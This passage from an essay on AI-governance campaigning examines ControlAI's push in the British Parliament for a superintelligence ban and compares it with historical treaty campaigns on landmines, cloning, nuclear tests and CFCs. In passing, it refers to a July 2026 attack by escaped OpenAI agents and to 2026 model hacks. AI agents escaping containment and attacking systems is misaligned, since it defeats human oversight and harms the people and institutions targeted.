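One commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer. The commenter wrote that most of the advantages on Shlegeris's list would apply even more to a physicist, and compared them to the better light you get by looking for your keys under a streetlight. Finding a cheap measure that a company will adopt is easier than working out how the world should govern AI, so moderates may get clearer feedback partly because they have chosen an easier question.

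The feedback may also be biased. Company staff correct an outsider's mistakes according to their own views, so the outsider gradually adopts their assumptions about what is realistic. Friendship also makes it harder to conclude that someone's work is harmful. A defender of Shlegeris answered that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who are not generally doing harm. Shlegeris accepted that moderates are less free to criticise companies in public, but said he could still speak frankly in private, including to fairly large groups. Speaking frankly in private protects his own thinking but does little to inform legislators who never hear what he says there.

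A PauseAI volunteer disputed that activists are careless, but had struggled to get frank, two-way conversations with staff at the leading AI companies. This suggests that asking for a pause reduces access somewhat, at least to the companies that would have to stop. A group that demands a halt can look for expert critics elsewhere. MIRI says it wants to keep talking to very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial". The benefit Shlegeris describes comes from having to answer people who know the subject, and campaigners for a halt can get it too if such people are willing to argue with them.

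### ControlAI's plan

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tested the access claim on legislators. In December 2024 it began sending unsolicited emails to British parliamentarians, without a single contact in Parliament. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its Direct Institutional Plan, describes the work in four steps:

1. **Attention:** ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through emails.
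2. **Information:** Its staff brief each politician in person about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the policies that could prevent it.
3. **Persuasion:** The politician comes to care about the problem. Alfour considers this the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive, and says ControlAI mostly skips it.
4. **Action:** The politician does something about it. One legislator has little power alone, so ControlAI has to find a suitable task for each.

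Alfour thinks most lawmakers have never heard the argument. In his view, most AI policy groups misjudge which step is hard. They act as if lawmakers had heard it and needed careful persuading, so they worry about respectability. He says many experts warned ControlAI before the campaign began that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding regulation, and advised it to discuss current issues instead.

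Alfour also accuses much of the AI safety community of avoiding the subject of extinction. In his account, every kind of supporter has found a respectable alternative to telling the public and lawmakers plainly about it. Engineers test models, policy specialists join think tanks that hardly ever mention the risk to policymakers, and donors pay for both. He argues that each choice is defensible, but that together they left the public uninformed for a decade while the companies got ahead. He also thinks that if you work on AI policy because you fear extinction, it is dishonest not to make that clear, whether or not silence is good tactics.

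Alfour does not name the experts who warned him, so nobody can check what they advised. MIRI describes similar advice, so such warnings were probably common. But ControlAI itself campaigned on other subjects, including deepfakes, before it raised the money for a long campaign on superintelligence, so limited funds may explain some of the silence that Alfour attributes to avoidance.

### What lawmakers signed, and how many

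The fullest account of the results comes from lgonza and a co-author, who judge the campaign among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose these ties, along with the fact that ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft, and they invite criticism.

By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Ninety-three signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Of the politicians they met who were not already supporters, about 48.5 per cent signed after the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so about 47 people must have signed by email or before their meeting. The politicians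 who agreed to meet were probably more receptive than those who ignored the email, so the rate is a poor guide to how the rest of Parliament would respond.

These figures count strongly against the warning that lawmakers would refuse to listen. They say less about full demands, because of what the lawmakers signed. The statement has three parts:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
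- Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, but "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security."
- Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks if the government keeps its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The signatories asked the government to keep a promise it had already made, and attributed the warning about extinction to other people. They did not ask for a halt, a pause or a ban, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who became the campaign's main ally in the Commons, took the promise to mean making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Another signatory could take it to mean safety plans and audits. The result is good evidence that a group can talk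 about extinction and still be heard, but an incrementalist could do that as well as MIRI could.

The comparison with other campaigns also changes if we count only MPs, whose votes matter most for passing a law. lgonza's co-written study covers eight other British campaigns, and the table shows three of them, with rates calculated from the study's figures.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per year | Parliamentary staff |
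|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | Climate Change Act | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI was about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, but its cause was the least familiar. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Before the People's Pledge launched, 61 per cent of the British public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson joined within ten days of the launch. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little.

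ControlAI may also be gaining supporters more slowly. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reported more than 110 supporters by the end of January 2026, or about eight a month. Over the next three months the total rose by at most fifteen, or five a month. Perhaps the most willing politicians signed first, though by then the staff were also working on legislation.

### What a signature is worth

Critics of Alfour's essay thought that politicians give up almost nothing by signing. One counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters at the time and searched for what five of them had said about AI. The critic found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. The search turned up nothing from the others, or only remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic also found a motion on AI from the same winter that 33 MPs had signed, and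 concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and will readily sign things against it.

A letter of 3 February 2026 on TheyWorkForYou (2026), a website that tracks Parliament, supports this. It asks for "strong AI regulation", mainly because of tools that produce sexualised imagery, and does not rely on fear of superintelligence. Lake and Anneliese Dodds both signed it, and Dodds is also on ControlAI's list of supporters.

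Alfour replied that the critic had ignored the briefings and two debates in the House of Lords. He argued that experts had been wrong to call the subject unmentionable, and the signatures support that. But his essay also dismissed people who test models or advise think tanks, and the critic fairly answered that this needs evidence that ControlAI's method works better than theirs. Alfour thinks model testing is a distraction, yet Lake, one of ControlAI's best supporters, drew heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in a speech on superintelligence.

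Another commenter said that a politician needs only information to sign a vague statement, but has to accept the whole argument to pass a law that stops companies from making money. Alfour answered that he wanted "an incremental sequence" of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. ControlAI therefore asks individual politicians for small steps first, though its goal is strict.

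### From signatures to a bill

The Lords debates took place in January 2026, one about extinction and the other about a possible international moratorium. They were easy to arrange, since the House of Lords debates several subjects every working day and has limited power, but they let peers put strict demands on the record. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition. When Baroness Berger, a leading supporter of ControlAI, asked about superintelligence the next month, the government's spokesman, Lord Leong, answered seriously. He promised to legislate "where necessary" but carefully, without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

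On 18 March, Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to a bill on cyber security. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the amendment could give superintelligence its first legal definition. NC12 would not stop anyone from building more advanced AI, so like MIRI's off-switch it is a partial measure that would make a later halt easier. The Commons had not considered it by early May.

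The request became much stricter on 8 September, when Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to ban superintelligence. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. People who intentionally or recklessly helped to develop such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The bill would also ban AI research in which the systems choose the goals, designs or methods without a person's approval at each important stage. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain abilities, such as hacking and manipulation, and the government would have to seek an international prohibition.

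Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence about full demands than the earlier statement, because nobody could mistake it for a call for safety plans. ControlAI had kept or won the support of a large group of parliamentarians after stating its full demand.

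The letter shows less about how making the demand would affect a politician with a career ahead, because peers do not face elections and a former minister has already held office. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, was able to make the case for a prohibition through RUSI, a long-established defence institute, calling it "in principle, something on which all governments should be able to agree" (Browne, 2026). An unknown campaigner making the same argument might be received differently. ControlAI has partly avoided the risk to its access and credibility by winning over people who already have credibility and letting them make the request.

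July's attack by escaped OpenAI agents may also explain some of the support for a ban, though not the 125 signatures, which came before it. The Commons science committee asked the AI minister about the attack in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter sent four days before Sobel introduced his bill. Supporters also wanted different things. In July, Berger told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI, along with guardrails and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat.

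The government refused to back the bill. It did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support the bill had little chance, since bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI rules but could not agree how far they should go.

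On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Burnham used the forum that the 70 parliamentarians had suggested but did not adopt the prohibition they wanted. Their letter may have influenced him, though the year's incidents were reason enough to act.

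The government also put off a milder request than ControlAI's, which weakens the incrementalist argument that ControlAI got nothing because it asked for too much. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with a new system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The committee did not get its bill either, despite its high standing.

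If asking for a halt reduces a group's access, the loss would matter most with ministers, who decide which bills the government supports. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI. ControlAI had about one, though it also briefed the prime minister's office. At the department then responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined. Moderate groups also had little access, and ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, so its low count doesn't show that ministers were avoiding it. If the government drafts its narrower security measures, its choice of which campaigners to consult will be a better test.

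### Whether lawmakers need voters behind them

PauseAI has a different explanation for why a briefing so seldom leads to a law. Its example is a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, believes it and does nothing. Acting would mean confronting an industry that her government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about AI. If she had heard from worried constituents for six months, the same briefing would give her something she could defend to her colleagues. PauseAI wants to organise those constituents, and argues that they would help any serious safety law, whether or not it required a pause.

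PauseAI's real-life example is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who agreed with the group at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. One politician's remark is weak evidence, and PauseAI made the argument while appealing for money. Politicians may also ask for public support as a polite way to end a conversation. But if PauseAI is right, Alfour's four steps leave out the hardest part, making it safe for a convinced politician to act.

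ControlAI's own figures give mixed support. Thousands of its British subscribers had used a mailing tool to send politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The three people who briefed politicians did far better, getting about one signature for every two meetings. Emails may still matter later, when a politician who has already signed must decide whether to vote against the party leadership.

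Earlier British campaigns suggest that having many supporters helps only if a campaign uses them to put pressure on legislators. The Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had a team in Parliament to follow up. The government announced a climate change bill within 18 months, and Parliament passed it two years later. Greenpeace's Climate Vote later collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but it sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates and had little direct contact with Parliament. By comparison, PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew 300 people.

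## What earlier campaigns for international bans show

A campaign to halt AI has to persuade many governments, some of them rivals, whereas the British climate campaigns had to persuade only one parliament. Attempts to restrict a weapon or technology by treaty are therefore a closer comparison. The four cases below differ in both strategy and result. Opponents of landmines got a full ban by going ahead without the countries that objected. At the United Nations, governments that wanted to ban all human cloning refused to accept less, and nobody got a binding treaty. Governments negotiating over nuclear tests accepted a partial ban and took another 33 years to agree on a full one. Governments trying to protect the ozone layer also began with partial measures, but within three years they replaced them with a phase-out.

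| Campaign | Strictest demand | What governments agreed | Votes or members | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Ban on all anti-personnel mines | Limits on design and use, 1996; full ban, 1997 | 122 countries signed the ban in 1997; 166 members at its peak | About 161 members after five withdrawals |
| Human cloning | Ban on all human cloning | Non-binding declaration, 2005 | 84 for, 34 against, 37 abstentions | No global treaty |
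| Nuclear tests | Ban on all tests | Ban on all but underground tests, 1963; full ban, 1996 | US Senate approved the first by 80 to 19 and rejected the second by 51 to 48 | First treaty in force, second not |
| Ozone | Phase-out of the main chemicals | Cuts of up to half, 1987; phase-out, 1990 | 24 countries and the European Community signed at first; 198 parties now | In force and repeatedly tightened |

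### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when somebody steps on them, often decades after the war ends. In 1992 six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which asked governments to stop using, making, storing and selling them. The main international rules at the time, set out in a protocol to a 1980 weapons convention, limited how armies could use mines.

Governments revised that protocol in May 1996. Mines now had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct after a time, and most others had to either self-destruct or be kept in fenced and guarded areas. Countries could delay some of these requirements for nine years. The negotiators worked by consensus, so any government could block a stricter rule.

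The campaigners called the result inadequate, and some governments agreed. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every country to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a total ban. Only governments that endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final talks, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. At those talks, in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States. The treaty forbids reservations, so countries that join cannot opt out of any clause.

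This full demand survived intact because the organisers chose a forum in which opponents had no veto, and they were willing to go ahead without them. As a result, China, Russia and the United States never joined (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). All three did accept the weaker rules of the revised 1996 protocol, which therefore still cover the largest armies. The ban covers the countries that were willing to give up mines.

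Incrementalists might see the 1996 landmine rules as a step towards the ban, since their weakness gave campaigners a new argument for it. But about forty governments already supported a ban when the 1996 talks ended, so the ban might have come without the rules.

A ban on landmines is useful even if some countries stay out, because every army that gives up mines spares people who would have stepped on them. Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The value of a halt on AI depends more on whether certain countries join. If every country except the United States and China stopped, the companies closest to superintelligence could carry on, so AI campaigners could not copy the Ottawa method unless at least one of those two governments was leading it.

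The ban also influenced countries that had not joined. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines for many years and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It did not transfer any that the treaty prohibits until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. That restraint was a policy the next government could reverse, and in December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would allow commanders to use mines anywhere in the world.

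Members have also begun to leave the antipersonnel land mine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended withdrawal, arguing that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty*. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reported that Finland followed on 10 January 2026, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave 20 February as the date of Poland's withdrawal. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

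Only five of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members have left, but all five border Russia, which never gave up its mines. They had joined between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely. The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war, so Ukraine tried to suspend its membership in July 2025. The other members ruled that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they cannot make Ukraine comply. A halt on AI that left out a strong rival would probably be under most strain in the countries that feared that rival most.

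### Human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned embryo to produce a baby. They did not ask for a ban on therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos to obtain stem cells for research and medicine. The following year they suggested an incremental strategy of dealing with reproductive cloning first and leaving other kinds for later talks.

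The United States, Costa Rica, Italy and others wanted one treaty to ban human cloning for both reproduction and research. They thought that making an embryo and then destroying it for research took a human life, and that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would tacitly approve research cloning. American officials also argued that the narrower ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories had stocks of cloned embryos, nobody could be sure of stopping a doctor from implanting one.

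In November 2003 the UN's legal committee had two rival draft resolutions before it, one for a total ban and one for a narrower ban. Iran then proposed, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, postponing the subject for two years. Belgium, which wanted the narrower ban, spoke for the delay, and Spain, which wanted the total ban, spoke against it. Presumably both expected the total ban to win if the committee voted on the drafts. The committee approved the delay by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions.

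The General Assembly shortened the delay to a year, but the two sides were no closer in 2004. According to the United Nations summary of the talks, the committee avoided another divisive vote on 19 November by giving up on a treaty and taking up an Italian text for a non-binding declaration. The committee approved the declaration the next February by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions.

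The UN declaration calls on countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is "incompatible with human dignity" (United Nations, 2005). A government that considers therapeutic cloning compatible with human dignity can therefore read the declaration as permission to continue. Belgium said it would not be bound by the declaration, and Singapore complained that supporters of the total ban had hijacked the debate, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* judged the declaration to be "of little consequence".

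Supporters of partial measures have good reason to cite the failed attempt at a UN treaty on human cloning. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reports that every UN member agreed on the terms of a treaty against reproductive cloning, but no such treaty exists. The Washington Times (2005) attributed the failure to the Bush administration's fight to widen the ban. The same thing happened in Congress, where the House voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban both reproductive and research cloning and the Senate passed neither bill. The United States still has no federal law that bans reproductive cloning outright.

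A narrower ban succeeded among fewer countries. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another and largely leaves embryo research to national law. It came into force in 2001 for the countries that had ratified it.

The governments that held out for a total ban at the UN may still have negotiated sensibly. A government that thinks a partial treaty would give the world's approval to killing embryos will consider that treaty worse than none, so it should refuse it even if a total ban is unlikely. The other side also preferred no treaty to a total ban, because it thought the ban would block cures.

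Few supporters of an AI halt see partial laws this way. They usually expect a weak law to achieve almost nothing, not to be much worse than no law. Nate Soares of MIRI was heartened when California's legislators introduced stricter bills in December 2026, even though the bills fell short of a halt. An opponent of embryo research would not have welcomed Belgium's draft in the same way. The deadlock could still recur if most governments agreed to prohibit superintelligence and a few insisted on stopping all frontier development, because they thought a narrower treaty would legitimize all development short of superintelligence.

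### Nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests for eight years before they settled for a partial one. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the early proposals as propaganda. A government that wants to avoid an agreement can always propose one so comprehensive that the other side will refuse it. In 1955 the Soviet Union offered a test ban as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed every foreign military base, which it knew the United States could not accept. In 1957 President Eisenhower supported a ban only if the Soviet Union accepted inspections and both sides stopped making material for bombs, a proposal that was just as certain to fail.

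Serious talks began in 1958, when scientists from both sides concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a full ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years while they negotiated. They could not agree on inspections, which the Soviet government regarded as a cover for spying. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance. The Soviet Union had just resumed such tests and replied that it would accept only a full ban. The four countries with nuclear weapons carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record.

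After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted more. By July 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer but would accept a ban that needed no inspections. American negotiators flew to Moscow with instructions to get the most comprehensive treaty they could. They telephoned the Soviet geophysicists who understood underground tests, but nobody answered. In ten days the negotiators agreed on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

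The Limited Test Ban Treaty left underground testing legal, and EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that such testing increased. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until September 1996, by 158 votes to 3. That treaty can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. Even so, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

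Kimball and Boese argue that the 1963 treaty "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a full ban, because it ended the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023) makes the same argument. Parents had marched because radioactive fallout was getting into their children's milk, and after 1963 much less of it did. The public had good reason to become complacent, since the treaty had solved the problem that worried most people. But it didn't stop governments from developing better bombs, which was what arms control experts wanted.

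Opinion polls fit this account. The historian Paul Boyer cites surveys in which 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16 per cent did by the mid-1960s. But the crises over Berlin and Cuba had also passed by then, which would have calmed people without any treaty. The same post on Peace and Health Blog credits the treaty and the disarmament campaign behind it with helping to reduce hostility between the superpowers. Public pressure may therefore have weakened partly because the danger had fallen.

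Kimball and Boese describe another drawback of the treaty, which campaigners mention less often. To win the support of America's military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, which employed many of the scientists who opposed a full ban. Climate researchers hope that a first policy will enrich the companies that would gain from a second one, but this treaty strengthened opponents of the next step.

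This doesn't show that the negotiators should have refused the partial treaty. They arrived hoping for a full ban and found that Khrushchev would not allow any inspections. If they had left without a treaty, the public might have stayed angry about fallout, but only because the fallout would have continued. The full ban also faced obstacles unrelated to public opinion, including the difficulty of telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Refusing the partial treaty would have made sense only to somebody who thought a few more years of protest would overcome them.

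A partial AI law could weaken public pressure in the same way if it dealt only with the visible harm. Suppose a law made companies contain their models well enough to end hacks like those of 2026, but let them keep building more capable models inside their own data centres. The public would have less to be angry about, and the development that most frightens MIRI would continue out of public view. Campaigners could reduce this risk by making sure the first law also makes the remaining activity visible, for example by requiring companies to publish what their unreleased models can do.

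### The ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists showed that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in 1985 that committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts. American negotiators then proposed freezing CFC use and eventually cutting it by as much as 95 per cent. The European Community, whose companies exported a large share of the world's supply, wanted little more than a cap on production.

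Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a compromise, on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it to 20 per cent below those levels in the mid-1990s and 50 per cent below by the end of the decade. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The US Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none.

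Halving the use of CFCs, as the first version of the Montreal Protocol required, would have slowed the damage to the ozone layer but not ended it. The gases last for decades in the atmosphere, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that emissions needed to fall by about 85 per cent just to stop their concentration from rising. Anyone who wanted to end the damage had to rely on a later, stricter version of the treaty. Similarly, campaigners who think only strict AI regulation is enough have to rely on whatever follows a partial law.

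In this case the stricter version came quickly. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, and developing countries followed in 2010. All 198 parties, including every UN member, are now bound by some version of the treaty. In 2016 the parties extended it to some substitute gases that don't harm ozone but warm the climate. A UN scientific panel reported in 2023 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

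New evidence did much to build support for ending the use of CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers still disagreed about its cause during the Montreal talks. Within weeks of the signing, measurements from aircraft linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, where most of the affected voters and companies were. DuPont, the largest producer, had told American senators earlier that month that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, but before the end of March it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

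The treaty made it easy to act on this evidence. It required the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. They could tighten the cuts for any chemical already on the list without sending a new treaty to every national parliament. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could make a decision that bound all of them, provided that it included countries responsible for at least half of the parties' consumption. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

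The treaty also gave countries reasons to join and stay, and companies reasons to support it. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost customers. In London the richer members created a fund to help developing countries pay for new equipment, and China and India, which had stayed out, joined within about two years. Companies that had invested in substitutes wanted CFCs off the market because CFCs were cheaper to make.

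Both the test ban and the Montreal Protocol began as partial measures, which let nuclear testing and CFC production continue. After 1963, testing moved underground, out of public sight, and its supporters got more money. The remaining damage to the ozone layer became easier to see after 1987, and the largest CFC producers came to profit from a stricter rule. These cases suggest that whether a partial AI law leads to a halt may depend partly on what the public can see after it passes and which companies would gain from a stricter law. The outlook for company support is discouraging, since nobody sells a substitute for frontier AI that would become more valuable if frontier AI were illegal.

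### Gamson's 53 protest groups

Four cases can illustrate how a strategy works or fails, but not how often it does. The sociologist William Gamson tried to measure success across a range of movements in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Giugni still called it perhaps the most systematic attempt to study what movements achieve in *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998).

Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, they were a random sample from hundreds, which is unusual because researchers normally choose movements they have already heard of. To qualify, a group had to be trying to organise people who were not yet politically active and to influence someone outside its own membership. The sample included trade unions, reform societies and revolutionary parties.

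Gamson measured success in two ways, which together give four possible outcomes. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for. It won new advantages if those people got what the group asked for, during the campaign or soon after.

| Outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
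| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

Of the 53 groups, 26 (49 per cent) won new advantages. Six of those did so without their opponents' acceptance, which might interest incrementalists who worry about access. MIRI might note that opponents accepted five other groups but gave them no new advantages.

Success differed most between groups that wanted something from their opponents and groups that wanted to remove them from power or destroy them. Of the 37 groups that did not seek to displace anybody, 68 per cent won new advantages, while only one of the 16 that sought to displace someone succeeded (6 per cent). Fuller gives the example of early labour organisations. Some that asked employers for concessions got them, while those that wanted workers to take over the companies did not succeed. Gamson also found that groups with a single issue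 did better than groups with several.

Other researchers reanalysed the data, which Gamson had published in full. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) used statistical methods that could weigh several causes at once. They found that not trying to displace opponents was the best predictor of success, followed by the number of allies, a lack of internal splits, specific and limited goals, and willingness to use sanctions. Two years later, Mirowsky and Ross concluded that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more than outside support or the political situation.

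Jack Goldstone disagreed with much of this in 1980. According to Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that the important factor was a national crisis such as a war or depression. He also thought Gamson had miscoded some groups. In 1992 Frey and colleagues ran the analysis on Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's corrections and one with their own. Groups without displacement goals or internal splits did better at winning new advantages. The result about displacement has therefore held up better than the findings about organisation and tactics.

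The result is harder to apply to AI, because a demand can be strict without displacing anyone. A halt on frontier development is a single-issue demand that would leave the companies' owners in place and let them keep selling their existing models. But it would also end the work OpenAI and Anthropic exist to do, and their managers may resist it as if it were an attempt to abolish the companies. A researcher using Gamson's categories could reasonably code MIRI's demand as displacement or not. A campaign to nationalise the companies or break them up would be a much clearer case of displacement, even if it let AI development continue at full speed.

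Steedly and Foley's finding about "specific and limited" goals comes closer to supporting the incrementalists' case. But it combines two properties, and a full demand can be specific without being limited. "Stop training more powerful models" is such a demand, while "make AI safe" could mean almost anything.

FutureEd's *Science of Advocacy* (2019), which draws on interviews and academic studies, instead concludes that modest policy changes are the hardest to win. It compares policy to an object on a table, which takes a hard push to get moving and then is "more likely to travel a foot than an inch". This suggests that campaigners should have an ambitious proposal ready when policy does start to move. It doesn't show that ambitious demands cause policy to move, and California passed SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a larger bill.

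### How far the comparison reaches

People can draw almost any lesson from four cases by choosing which one to stress, and a fifth might change the conclusion. Even in Gamson's sample, only 16 groups sought displacement, and if three more had won, their success rate would have risen from 6 to 25 per cent. Trade unions also made up a large part of the sample. Critics pointed out that the groups' outcomes were not independent, because one group's victory can help or hurt another.

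Scholars also tend to study movements that were strong or successful. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* gives the example of research on protests against nuclear power, which covers France, Germany and the United States far more often than countries such as Belgium or Canada, where the protests were weak. Gamson's random sample avoids most of this bias, but comparisons of famous treaties do not. Campaigns for bans that no government took up have left few records, and nobody knows how many made full demands.

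A deeper problem is that campaigners choose their demands partly by judging what they can win. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, half on easy issues and half on hard ones. Whatever the size of its demand, a campaign has an 80 per cent chance of success on an easy issue and a 10 per cent chance on a hard one. If campaigners make full demands on 40 of the easy issues and 10 of the hard ones, and partial demands on the rest, full demands will succeed 66 per cent of the time and partial demands only 24 per cent. An observer would wrongly conclude that asking for everything nearly triples the chance of success. If the most desperate campaigners make the largest demands, full demands will instead look less effective than they are, which may explain part of Gamson's result about displacement.

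The cases also differ from AI in how easily governments can check that others are complying. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air, and only a few dozen companies made them. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that countries could detect from outside one another's borders and allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. AI development also has parts that are easier to monitor than others, since large data centres are much easier to find than research on algorithms. Governments may therefore find it easiest to agree first on limits to large training runs and leave research unrestricted, which would let it continue as underground testing did after 1963.

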